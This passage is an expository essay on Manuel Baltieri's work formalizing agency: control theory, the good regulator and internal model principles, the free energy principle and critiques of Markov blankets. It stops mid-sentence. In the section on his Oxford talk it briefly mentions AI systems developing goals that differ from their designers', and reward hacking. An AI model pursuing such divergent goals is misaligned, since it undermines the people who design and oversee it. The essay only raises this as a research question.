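# Manuel Baltieri on formalizing agency: free energy, internal models and good regulators

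## What Baltieri asks of alignment research: what makes a system an agent

Manuel Baltieri is a researcher at Araya, a company in Tokyo, who works on mathematical definitions of agents. In this literature, an agent is a system that acts to achieve something, but it is hard to say exactly which systems do. Throughout this work, he asks whether a system that achieves a goal must have a model of its environment, and in what sense of "model". By the 1970s, cyberneticians and control engineers had answers for machines far simpler than any present-day AI. The question also matters for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, because alignment researchers often describe AI systems as having goals and models of the world.

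Baltieri's *Academic CV* lists a 2019 doctorate from the University of Sussex, with a thesis on active inference, a method for modelling agents with the mathematics of probabilistic inference. After a fellowship at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, he joined Araya in November 2021. Sussex also lists him as an honorary senior research fellow (*Dr Manuel Baltieri*). His main field is artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry. He helped organise the field's international conference in 2022 and 2023 and joined the board of its society in November 2023.

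### A thermostat and the vocabulary of control

The basic object is a dynamical system. Baltieri (2023), in *A history of studies of agency*, defines the simplest kind as a pair (X, α), where X is a set of states and α is a rule that takes each state to the next one. A rolling ball and a hurricane are both dynamical systems. The definition doesn't include goals, so a theory of agents has to add something to it.

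Take a room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Suppose that each minute the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature T and the temperature outside, E, and gains 2 degrees if the heater is on:

next T = T + 0.1 × (E − T) + 2h

Here h is 1 when T is below 20 and 0 otherwise. With 5 degrees outside, a room at 19 degrees warms to 19.6 and then to 20.1, when the heater cuts out and the room drops to 18.6. After that, the temperature stays between 18.5 and 20.5. This is a feedback loop, because the temperature sets the switch, which in turn changes the temperature. Engineers call the thermostat the *controller*, the heated room the *plant*, and the weather, which keeps disturbing the room, the *environment*. *Regulation* means keeping the plant inside a chosen set of acceptable states. If anything from 18 to 21 degrees is acceptable, this thermostat regulates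 the room. When it is 5 below zero outside, the thermostat fails, because the room settles at 15 even with the heater always on.

A thermostat has a switch with two positions and does not forecast the weather. But the switch is on more of the time when the weather is colder, so its behavior carries some information about the weather. Whether that information counts as a model is debatable.

Several well-known results seem to settle the argument in favour of models. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* of 1970 is the claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The *internal model principle* is a family of results in control theory according to which, under stated assumptions, a successful controller contains a model of whatever generates its disturbances. The *free energy principle* is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that any system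 that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly a set of beliefs fits what the system senses.

### The Tokyo talk and three kinds of theory

Baltieri presented this material at the Japan AI Alignment Conference on 12 March 2023. In *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, Baltieri (2023) based his motivation on what he called "limited contact" with alignment, and suggested that the two fields might share an interest in systems with models and systems with goals. He informally defined agents as systems that act autonomously and with a purpose, to achieve goals in an environment.

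That definition is reasonable, but it relies on "autonomously", "purpose" and "goals", which are about as hard to define as "agent". To illustrate the difficulty, he made a chart that includes a hurricane, an octopus, the Watt governor that regulated steam engines, a Tesla and ChatGPT. Lenia, a computer simulation that produces creature-like blobs, appears three times, each time with a question mark.

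Baltieri sorted the formal theories that try to do better into three classes: prediction-based, causality-based and relational. A month earlier, his lecture *First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023), given at Hokkaido University's winter school, had covered the same classes in more detail. The theories' inventors had various aims, such as formalizing individuality or consciousness, but he read all the theories as being about agency.

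On **prediction-based** theories, a system is an agent if treating it as one helps an observer predict it. These theories draw on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by crediting it with beliefs and desires. One example is behavioural compression, which Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018. An observer looks for the goal that best explains a record of the system's behaviour, then for the simplest description that involves no goals, and compares the two. Assuming that a chess program is trying to checkmate you lets you predict far more than any short list of reflexes would. For the thermostat, "it wants the room at 20" and "the contact closes below 20" are nearly equivalent, so the observer gains very little by talking about goals.

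The free energy principle belongs here too, by Baltieri's sorting, and so does a measure of individuality from Krakauer and colleagues. They ask how much the present states of a system, S, and its environment, E, reveal about the system's next state, and split the answer in two:

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁) + I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁) is the information that the system's own present carries about its future, and the remaining term is what the environment adds. A system that predicts its own future well is a good candidate for an individual. But the measure comes with no rule for where the system ends and the environment begins, and it has no place for action, which is a strange thing to leave out of an account of agents. Baltieri's complaint about the whole class is that it gives no way to tell a real agent from a system that merely behaves like one. (Someone who follows Dennett all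 the way would reply that there is no such difference to find.)

**Causality-based** theories are meant to make agency a property of the system itself, independent of any observer. In the mechanised causal graphs of Kenton and colleagues (2022), for example, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this test the engineer who designed a thermostat is an agent but the thermostat is not. If the heater were replaced with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, making it colder, whereas the engineer would have wired it the other way round. For Baltieri, the difficulties are that somebody has to choose the graph's variables beforehand and that such experiments are hard to carry out in the real world. He listed independence from observers as an advantage of these theories, but added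 under disadvantages that it was "not really clear" whether the methods had it.

**Relational** theories locate agency in a system's relation to something else, such as an environment or an observer. Randall Beer, who models brain, body and environment as three coupled dynamical systems, holds that an animal fits its environment as long as disturbances don't push it outside the limits within which it can exist. Beer worked through a small case in full, using a glider in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across it. According to Baltieri's history lecture, Beer applied all 2²⁴ possible perturbations, nearly 17 million, to a glider in each of its two basic states. About 95% destroyed it in one state and about 99% in the other. The result is an exact list of the perturbations a glider survives. Baltieri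 asked the Tokyo audience whether surviving them makes the glider an agent. He objected that nobody had formalised Beer's notion of fit, and that things other than agents might have it.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor offered a different relational theory in 2022. An observer uses a rule, called an interpretation map, to assign each internal state of a system a belief about the outside world. On Baltieri's reading of the theory, the system counts as an agent if its states change just as a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs would. The beliefs can be false, which seems right, since people with badly mistaken beliefs are still agents. But this means the definition doesn't depend on the actual environment, and Baltieri worried that thermostats would count as agents.

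### Where the model is supposed to be

His own proposal was also relational, and it starts from the actual environment. In the Tokyo talk he called it a "synthetic internal model principle". Each part of the picture is a dynamical system with an input and an output:

oₜ = f(xₜ),  xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, iₜ)

The output o depends on a hidden state x, and the next hidden state depends on the current one and on the input i. An agent, if there is one, splits into a "brain" and a "body". The body exchanges inputs and outputs with both the brain and the environment, which don't interact directly. Baltieri asked whether there is still a map that relates the hidden states of the environment to those of the brain. If there is, the brain has something like a model of the environment. In the February lecture, Baltieri had called such a system a "proto-agent". The term is suitably cautious, since he also suspected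 that some systems that are not agents would meet the condition.

On a slide from Tokyo, Baltieri wrote that under the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle, the free energy principle and Ashby's law of requisite variety (roughly, that a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter), systems that control variables against disturbances "must contain/have/be a model of their environment". But containing a model is different from being one. A submarine might contain a chart of the seabed, or its hull might happen to have the shape of the seabed, and it would be odd if one theorem established both.

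His summary was much more guarded. He told the conference that models "should not be taken for granted, yet", though he added that this doesn't rule out systems with models that do impressive things. His caution was justified, because he had no proof that the map from environment to brain exists in general. He had also found what he called a "HUGE assumption" in the framework, which might be open loop, meaning that the agent's actions never feed back into the environment. The goals in the talk's title were still on the list of next steps. He was considering whether to treat them as further objects of the same kind as the systems or as adjustable parameters of those systems, and had not settled on either. His conclusion for alignment researchers was therefore conditional. If they may assume that a black box has a model, they can infer something about what is inside from patterns in its inputs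 and outputs.

### Defining agency or assuming it

Seven months later, on 4 October 2023, Baltieri spoke at Active Inference meets AI Alignment in Oxford. In *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, Baltieri (2023) placed alignment somewhere between worries about biased data and worries about superhuman AIs that try to kill everyone, with agency, reward hacking and the emergence of goals in the middle. His keywords were goals and autonomy. He wrote that systems with misaligned goals are "often not great" and that autonomous ones can be scary.

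This argument is quick but reasonable. If a navigation app optimises for the wrong thing, it sends its user down a bad road, and the user turns round. The wrong goal matters a good deal more when there is no user to correct it. So anyone deciding how worried to be about a particular system would want to know whether it has goals of its own and how far it acts without anybody's help, and a theory of agency is supposed to provide a way to tell. The Oxford definition also adds a clause, missing in Tokyo, that agents interact with their environments but are fundamentally distinct from them. That boundary is easy enough to draw for a robot, but much less clear for software spread over several data centres.

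Baltieri then divided the work into research that assumes agency and research that defines it. His example of the first is active inference, where the modeller starts with an agent in an environment it can only partly observe, much as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The open problems are then about how the agent behaves: whether its goals can come to differ from the ones its designers assigned ("Probably," he answered), whether its learning and inference algorithms are themselves aligned, and how it deals with other agents, human or otherwise.

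The free energy principle is his example of trying to define agency. Here the researcher starts with a system and has to work out whether there is an agent in it at all. Baltieri listed these problems:

- what separates agents from non-agents, a point on which he linked to an Alignment Forum post urging care before calling reinforcement learning policies "agents"
- whether non-agents can become agents over time
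- whether parts that are not agents can combine into one
- how agents develop goals of their own

He added everything from the other list as well, since a theory that picks out the agents still has to explain how they behave.

The question about parts arises, for example, when a programmer connects a language model to a web browser and a calendar and runs them in a loop. The calendar is not an agent, and the language model arguably isn't either, but the combination books flights. Anyone who assumes that a system is an agent has to decide first which parts the system includes, and any safety result will hold only for that system.

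In Oxford, Baltieri used the internal model principle to support the idea that agents model their environments. He put the word "theorem" in scare quotes when he mentioned the good regulator result, and described the internal model principle as a version for dynamical systems that "actually does what it says (under several assumptions)". He still stated the principle narrowly, claiming only that the controller contains a model of *parts* of the environment once it has achieved control. For alignment, he drew the moral that AI systems which achieve goals do so by modelling their environment, but again warned against taking this for granted. The warning is justified because the moral is much broader than the principle, which doesn't cover a system that is still learning or that fails half the time.

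### Observers, and the later talks

There may be no fact of the matter for a theory of agency to capture. In *Vision*, an undated page on his website, Baltieri offers as an "unpopular opinion" that agency is mostly a series of choices that an observer makes. He adds, as a less unpopular opinion, that an interesting definition might come out of the word "mostly". If he is right, some of the Oxford questions change their meaning. Asking when a non-agent becomes an agent would largely mean asking when it becomes useful to somebody to describe it as one. This wouldn't make a dangerous system any safer, since its effects are the same under every description. But two laboratories could disagree about whether a system is an agent without either being wrong about the system.

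Baltieri cautions in *List of presentations* that his views may have changed since he gave the talks. He has kept in contact with the AI safety field. In *News*, he lists a 2024 podcast on "(actually) agentic AI" and a talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference, held in Tokyo on 5 and 6 April 2024.

Another talk that Baltieri lists under 2024, *On the interplay between goals and action-orientedness*, addresses the goals he had left out in Tokyo. Its abstract describes work in progress on models that depend on what an agent is trying to do. The work uses bisimulation, an idea from computer science. In its usual form for decision problems, two situations count as the same if every available action brings the same reward in both and leads to situations that also count as the same. An agent can then merge them without losing anything that matters for the task. The resulting model leaves out most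 of the environment, and what it keeps depends on the goal. A delivery robot, for instance, can ignore the colour of the doors it passes unless its task is to deliver to the red one. Baltieri points to reinforcement learning systems that already compress their problems in roughly this way.

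## The free energy principle: what it assumes and who does the predicting

The free energy principle has the widest scope of the results that seem to link success to having a model, because Friston means it to cover anything that persists. Baltieri has worked with its mathematics since his doctorate and has also co-written some of the more careful criticism of what people conclude from it.

### Variational free energy

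Bayesian inference works back from an observation y to a hidden state x that might have produced it. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022), which Baltieri co-wrote, uses the example of knocking on a watermelon to judge its ripeness. The sound is the observation, and the ripeness is the hidden state. A *generative model* assigns a joint probability p(x, y) to every combination of ripeness and sound. Bayes' theorem turns this into the posterior p(x | y), the probability that the melon is ripe given the sound.

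For a melon the calculation takes one line. With thousands of hidden variables it is usually hopeless, because it requires p(y), the overall probability of the observation, and that means adding up over every possible hidden state. Variational inference avoids the sum. You pick a family of simpler distributions q(x) and look for the one with the lowest *variational free energy*:

F(q) = D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | y)) − ln p(y)

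The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate belief q is from the true posterior. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second term doesn't depend on q, so changing q to lower F always brings q closer to the posterior. Minimising free energy therefore approximates Bayesian inference, and the result is exact if the family q is chosen from includes the posterior. F can be computed without the intractable posterior or second term because it also equals the average, under q, of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y), which needs only q and the generative model.

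Suppose half of all melons are ripe, and a knock sounds resonant on 90% of the ripe ones and 30% of the others. You knock on a melon and hear a resonant sound. If you stay at even odds, your free energy is 0.65. If you become certain that the melon is ripe, it is 0.80. It is lowest at the correct belief, 75%, where it equals −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

Unlike a statistician working with fixed data, an agent in active inference can act to change what it senses. It can therefore lower its free energy either by revising its beliefs to fit its observations or by acting to bring about observations that are probable under its model. The modeller represents a goal as a strong prior belief. For example, an agent given a strong prior belief that it will be warm can make that belief true by walking to a fire. To plan ahead, the agent scores sequences of actions by their *expected free energy*, which is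 low for sequences that probably lead to preferred states or teach the agent something.

### Seven steps, as of early 2021

In his Oxford talk, Baltieri summarised the free energy principle as the claim that a thing is a "thing" if and only if it minimises free energy. He wrote that expected free energy, the cost function of active inference, would ideally follow from the principle, "but it can stand without it". So a program that solves mazes by active inference doesn't confirm the principle, and it would still work if the principle were flawed.

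He also set out what the principle required "as of early 2021", in seven steps. In plainer words:

1. The system is a random dynamical system, so its states change by a rule that includes chance.
2. It has a single steady state. Wherever it starts, the share of time it spends in each state settles into the same pattern.
3. Its motion splits into a part that climbs towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. Baltieri noted that this is one of several equally valid ways to split it.
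4. At the steady state, the variables divide into internal, external and blanket variables, and the internal and external ones are independent of each other given the blanket. He marked this as an assumption, "not an implication", and it depends on somebody first selecting the internal or the external variables.
5. Independence in the steady-state statistics carries over to the dynamics, so that variables that are independent in the long run also don't push each other around directly. He called this an additional assumption and noted that it was a conjecture in a 2021 paper by Friston and colleagues.
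6. A map links the most likely internal state to the most likely external state, so that the internal variables model the external ones in some non-trivial sense. This too is an assumption, and he pointed to work by Aguilera and colleagues on possible problems with it.
7. Conclusion: the internal states *appear* to perform inference about the external states, by moving downhill on variational free energy.

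The first three steps limit which systems the principle covers. Taken literally, an animal's long-run pattern is that of a dead animal, so the principle can apply to a live one only approximately, over some stretch of its life. Step 6 matters most for whether successful systems must have models. It assumes the modelling relation, and the conclusion is about what the system appears to do. The 2025 theorem on embodied agents resembles this conclusion.

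Step 4 is also stronger than it looks. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary on the *Emperor* article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) give the example of a friend who hands you a phone number on a piece of paper, which you memorise and put in a box. Your brain and the box now share information that is nowhere in your current sensations or movements, which the blanket condition forbids. They point out that having senses and muscles between brain and world doesn't guarantee the condition. They suggest replacing the blanket's current state with its whole history, since everything you know about the box came in through your senses at some point. Virgo and Biehl later co-wrote the 2025 papers with Baltieri.

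The date on Baltieri's list matters because the theory keeps changing. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a blog post defending the principle, cites a 2022 version that describes whole paths through time and covers systems with no steady state. Criticism of step 2 may not apply to that version.

### The governor that expects its arms to hang at an angle

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops. To prevent this, James Watt's governor uses two heavy balls on hinged arms, mounted on a vertical spindle geared to the engine's flywheel. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again, until the speed settles.

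In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used this machine to argue against the view that thinking is computation over internal representations. A program doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and move the valve. The governor has no such stages. Its arm angle and the engine's speed continuously affect each other, and we can describe both with a pair of coupled equations that don't refer to representations. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist calling the arm angle a representation mostly because the parts all act on one another by force.

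Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave the governor a generative model anyway. Let ψ be the angle of the arms and ψ₀ the angle at which the engine's power matches its load. Near that balance point, the textbook equation for the engine's speed ω is

dω/dt = −sin(ψ₀) × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque. If the arms are too high, the engine slows down.

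Now treat the governor as an agent that observes its own arm angle and has beliefs about a hidden state x:

ψ = x + z
dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

In this model, the observation is the hidden state plus noise z, and the hidden state drifts back to ψ₀ at rate α, with noise w. If both noises are Gaussian, the free energy is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors, plus a term that depends only on the weights. The agent lowers the free energy by adjusting its estimate of x and its action a.

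Two assumptions then turn this agent into a governor. The first is that α is very large. The agent is so sure that x returns to ψ₀ that its estimate goes there and stays, whatever it observes, and perception effectively drops out. The second fixes the remaining constants, setting the weight on sensory errors to k/I and the effect of action on the angle to sin(ψ₀). What remains is

da/dt = −sin(ψ₀) × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

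which is the engine equation with the action in place of the speed.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the second assumption sets the constants to values that produce it. Baltieri and his co-authors say they impose one of these values "for convenience", and that any positive value would give a stabilising feedback loop. This suits their deflationary purpose. If a governor can be described as a predictor so easily, then being able to describe a brain as one is weak evidence about the brain. They add in a footnote that the engine could equally be treated as the agent, and the governor as the environment it is trying to control.

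Baltieri and colleagues attribute these predictions to the observer. The noise terms express somebody's uncertainty about the machine, and somebody chose the very large α. Looking for them inside the governor would be a category mistake. Baltieri and colleagues borrow the physicist E. T. Jaynes's phrase "mind projection fallacy" for the habit of treating features of one's own knowledge as features of the world. Physicists don't suppose that an electron obeys Coulomb's law by calculating its distance to the next electron. Baltieri and colleagues still recommend active inference as a descriptive language, partly because it connects results from control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

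Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, put the same point as a difference between being a model and having one. The governor *is* a model of its environment to an external observer, whereas a brain that runs a generative model to predict its sensory input *has* one. They think the difference is one of degree, and that it is reasonable to say a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions. The governor fails this test, because saying that it expects its arms to be at ψ₀ predicts no movement that the feedback equation doesn't. A brain might pass, for example if you found a burst of activity when an expected sound failed to arrive, as you might if the brain has a model.

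### Agents that don't know what they did

In an active inference program, the agent clearly has the model, because the programmer put it there. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents that know their own past actions with ones that don't. A team from Araya, Sussex and Hokkaido University ran the experiment, and Baltieri is the paper's corresponding author.

Standard theories of movement hold that the brain keeps a copy of its motor commands, the "efference copy", so that it can account for the effects of its own movements. Active inference has traditionally not used one. An agent without this copy, called "action-unaware", has to infer its past actions from its observations. It treats each complete sequence of actions as a hypothesis about its own past and future, and the free energy rises for sequences that don't fit its observations. An "action-aware" agent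 has a record of its past actions, so it only needs to compare possible future actions.

The team trained ten agents of each kind on two small tasks. In both, the agents could see which tile they were on, and each action had a fixed effect that they had to learn. The first task was a T-shaped maze with the goal in the left arm. The agents had 100 episodes of three moves each, with 64 possible sequences of moves per episode. The action-aware agents all failed in the first six episodes, but from episode 33 they succeeded with only a few lapses. The action-unaware agents reached that point at episode 36 and made a few more mistakes overall.

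In the second task, agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Six of the 256 possible move sequences were optimal. All ten action-aware agents succeeded for the first time in episode 37, and all ten action-unaware agents in episode 38. Neither group sustained this success rate, which fell below 50% in some later episodes, with the worst drops among the action-unaware agents. From about episode 60 to the last episode, 180, it stayed mostly above 60%.

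The team concluded that agents that don't know which actions they have taken can overall match agents that do, despite a severe disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably not that severe in these mazes, because an agent that has learned what its actions do can usually work out how it moved by comparing its previous tile with its current one. This would be harder in fog or on a slippery floor. Action-unaware agents also need much more computation. An action-aware agent updates one set of beliefs about its past, while an action-unaware agent updates one for every possible sequence of actions. With four actions, ten moves give more than a million sequences.

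These agents have models in a much stronger sense than the governor does. Each one stores a table of what every action does on every tile, and the team printed the learned tables to compare them with the true ones. But this can't show that agents in general need models, because active inference assumes from the start that an agent has one.

### Blankets on the map and in the territory

The programmer also decides where the agent ends and the maze begins. More ambitiously, many supporters of the free energy principle use the Markov blankets of step 4 to find such boundaries in nature. Baltieri (2021), in a post also called *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, credits the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg with leading the work that challenged this use of them.

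The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to calculation. Suppose your neighbour John has promised to phone if he hears your burglar alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. To predict whether he will phone, you need to know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Once you know both, knowing whether a burglar, a cat or a power surge set off the alarm doesn't improve your prediction. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

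The alarm and the tinnitus form a blanket around John's phone call, but not a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues call such blankets "Pearl blankets" and compare them to the contour lines on a map. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries, such as a cell membrane, and so more like the mountains. They trace the shift from one to the other largely to a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" clump together. Friston labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal, worked out their blanket, and found that the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much like a membrane. But he chose the number eight, and he also chose to count electrochemical forces between particles and ignore the Newtonian ones. Since the forces acted only at short range, it is not very surprising that a particle's blanket was nearby.

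Bruineberg and his co-authors use the knee-jerk reflex to show what can go wrong when blankets are treated as boundaries. The neurons in the spine that make a leg kick can fire because the patient decides to kick or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. The patient's motor command and the hammer are then both direct causes of the neurons' firing, which puts the hammer in the motor command's blanket. If blankets are boundaries, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary with the world. Adding the tendon to the graph, between the hammer and the neurons, takes the hammer out of the blanket. But this makes things worse for the idea that blankets are real boundaries, since the patient's boundary shouldn't move when somebody draws a more detailed graph.

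"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" concludes that supporters of the principle must choose between two kinds of Markov blanket. Pearl blankets are harmless but can't settle where an agent ends. Friston blankets could, but only with extra premises about how the mathematics maps onto the world, and all the interesting conclusions may come from those premises rather than from the mathematics.

Wanja Wiese (2022) makes what is probably the strongest objection to the critique in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?* Wiese argues that, apart from claims about the boundaries of minds, most philosophical uses of the principle depend on the idea that a system's internal states encode a probability distribution over what is outside it, not on Markov blankets. These uses do presuppose some boundary between a system and its environment, but so do many other theories of mind. If Wiese is right,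 the critique applies to fewer uses of the principle than it seems to.

The article itself partly answers this by quoting several supporters who do make claims about boundaries. A 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues, for example, calls its own claims "ontological". The criticism therefore still applies, though more narrowly. Wiese's preferred idea also requires someone to specify which states are internal before those states can encode anything, which repeats step 4.

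Seth and colleagues object instead that the split is too sharp. A modeller can start with a blanket as a mere tool and add biological detail, such as how a cell rebuilds its own membrane, until the model amounts to a real claim about mechanisms. This is a fair description of how models improve, but the evidence for the membrane then comes from biology, and Bruineberg and his co-authors can still ask what the blanket added. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) criticises them from the other side, arguing that their critique doesn't go far enough because Friston blankets wouldn't achieve what their supporters want even if everyone accepted them.

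### Is the principle too general to pick out agents?

Many systems minimise free energy. Bruineberg and his co-authors cite the Watt governor, a model of the Earth's climate and a model of enzyme reactions. If all of these qualify, a supporter can't single out agents by considering only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy, unless they are willing to say that the climate is an agent.

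Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical complaint, quoted in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that because the principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains, it is probably a bad starting point for understanding how human brains work. He also finds it easier to think about a feedback controller directly than through the principle. Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, mind, agency*, add that the principle leaves out what an organism's behaviour is for. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room, and evolution has not produced animals like that. The usual answer is that animals "expect" to be fed and warm, and a dark room would not meet those expectations. This answer works, but only because the modeller writes the animal's needs into the model.

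In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), defenders of the principle accept that it covers governors and swinging pendulums, and count this generality as an advantage. They pick out agents by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums that fall into step can be described as inferring each other's states, but this is only a description, and neither can actively change its relation to the other. An adaptive system selects actions that minimise the free energy it expects in the future. Their example, from work by Tschantz and colleagues, is a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food.

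This is a good answer to the charge that the principle is useless, but on this account the principle alone doesn't identify agents. The reply to Byrnes makes the same point. It says that the principle "in itself, is not a theory of agency", whereas active inference is one, inspired by the principle but not derived from it. The extra condition also brings back the problem of the governor, because someone has to show that a system really compares possible futures, not just that it can be described that way. For the simulated bacterium, you can check this by reading the code. The simulation shows that an agent built this way can find food, but a real bacterium might find it with a mechanism much closer to a governor.

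## The internal model principle rewritten as Bayesian reasoning

The internal model principle covers far fewer systems than the free energy principle, but control theorists have proved it for the systems it does cover. In Oxford, Baltieri called it a "mini" free energy principle and listed a route from it to Bayesian inference as work in progress. He completed that route with Martin Biehl, Matteo Capucci and Nathaniel Virgo in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). Control engineers, neuroscientists and AI researchers all talk about internal models, and they ask in the paper whether these groups mean the same mathematical object. They don't claim a full answer, but they show how to read the engineers' kind of model as a set of beliefs.

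### A heater with a memory

Engineers used the principle long before anyone proved it. Suppose the room from the thermostat example, with 5 degrees outside, has a dial that can set any amount of heating instead of a switch. Holding the room at 20 degrees takes 1.5 degrees of heating per minute. If the controller sets the heating to 0.4 times the error, which is 20 minus the room's temperature, the room settles at 17. It can't stay at 20, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. A larger multiplier narrows the gap but can't close it.

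If the controller now has a memory, m, which it adds to the heating and which grows each minute by a tenth of the error, the room settles at exactly 20 and m settles at 1.5. When it is 5 below zero outside, m settles at 2.5 instead. In a modest sense m is a model of the weather, because its value depends on the outside temperature and, once the error is zero, it follows the same rule as that temperature, which is to stay constant. If the temperature outside fell steadily, the room would stay slightly below 20, and the controller would need a second memory for the rate of the fall.

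*The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) stated the general principle for linear systems. *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (Hepburn and Wonham, 1984) extended it to nonlinear systems in which the error drives the controller and tracking becomes perfect in the limit. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restated it using only sets and functions. Wonham illustrates it with Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat. Twain's teacher told him to learn the river so well that he could steer by the shape in his head and ignore the one in front of him.

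### What counts as a model

Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a relation between two systems. Let X and M be autonomous systems, meaning that they take no inputs and each state has a fixed successor. M models X if there is a map μ from the states of X to the states of M that satisfies

μ(next x) = next μ(x)

for every x, and if every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. Call this a *structural model*, to keep it apart from the generative models of active inference. A 12-hour clock is a structural model of a 24-hour clock. You can let an hour pass and then forget whether it is morning or afternoon, or forget first and then let the hour pass, and the 12-hour clock will show the same time. But a sign that shows only "morning" or "afternoon" is not a structural model of the clock, because "morning" is sometimes followed by "morning" and sometimes by "afternoon".

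The definition for systems with inputs adds a map between the inputs, so only an autonomous system can model an autonomous system. This is a problem for controllers, which normally take measurements. The definition also allows trivial models. If X is a pair of unconnected clocks, either clock is a structural model of the pair, although it contains no information about the other.

### Four assumptions and two theorems

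The version of the principle that Baltieri and colleagues reconstruct needs four assumptions:

1. *Coupled parts.* The environment changes by itself. The plant's next state depends on the plant, the environment and the controller, and the controller's next state depends on the controller and the plant.
2. *Settling.* Somebody has chosen target states for the environment and plant. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a forward-closed set, one it never leaves, that lies entirely within the targets.
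3. *Open loop.* Inside that set, the controller's next state depends only on its own current state.
4. *Lockstep.* Inside that set, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

Baltieri and colleagues prove, without the lockstep assumption, that the settled controller is a structural model of the whole settled system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. Adding the lockstep assumption gives Hepburn and Wonham's result, in which the controller is a structural model of the settled environment.

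The proof of the whole-system theorem uses a map μ that takes the whole system's state to the controller's part of it. The open-loop assumption guarantees that each controller state has a fixed successor, as a structural model requires. With lockstep, the environment's state determines the whole system's state, so the map can start from the environment instead. Baltieri and colleagues consider the whole-system result the stronger of the two theorems because it assumes less.

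The open-loop assumption comes from the idea of error feedback. A controller that responds only to errors runs by itself when there are none, as the heater's memory does at exactly 20 degrees. But this is a strong assumption, and Baltieri had worried about it since his March 2023 talk. He and his co-authors give the example of a controller that works in noise and allows some error around its target. It has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within that margin, so it is never autonomous.

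An ordinary thermostat violates the assumption even without noise. When it is 5 degrees outside, the thermostat keeps the room within the acceptable range, but after a minute of heating, the heater may stay on or switch off depending on the room's temperature. The theorems therefore don't apply to such a familiar regulator.

Wonham's partial defence is to derive the open-loop condition from robustness. Suppose that regulation stays perfect when the parameters of the environment and plant vary, and that these variations can move both through all their states while the controller's state stays fixed. Then the controller's next state can't depend on the state of the environment or plant. This is a good reason to expect open-loop behaviour from a perfect and very robust regulator, but a weaker reason to expect it from ordinary regulators, which are only approximately right.

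Baltieri and colleagues find the lockstep assumption even harder to justify, and write that they can't see how to motivate it in practice. Wonham treats it as part of stability, comparing the environment to an orchestra and the rest of the system to an attentive but passive audience. When a stable system is under a steady outside influence, the effect of its starting state fades, so its state eventually depends only on that influence. This is true of the heater with a memory, where each outside temperature leads to one room temperature and one value of m, but not of the thermostat, where the room can settle at a range of temperatures when it is a constant 5 degrees outside. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, later proved a result that drops these assumptions.

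The map μ belongs to a description that an engineer gives from outside, so even where the theorems apply, they don't locate a model inside the controller. Baltieri and colleagues infer from μ that somebody must have designed the controller to predict, in some way, how the whole system works. That is plausible for a heater, but the mathematics doesn't include a designer, and the controller could equally have evolved.

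### When a state counts as a belief

A structural model relates states to states without involving beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues connect such models to beliefs using the interpretation maps from the Tokyo talk. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define these maps precisely in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*.

They start with a machine that has internal states y and receives inputs s. An interpretation has two parts. The *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden states h of some outside world. A *hidden Markov model* κ describes how that world is supposed to behave: at each step it moves to a new hidden state h′ and produces an input. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's new state always stands for the belief that Bayes' theorem would give:

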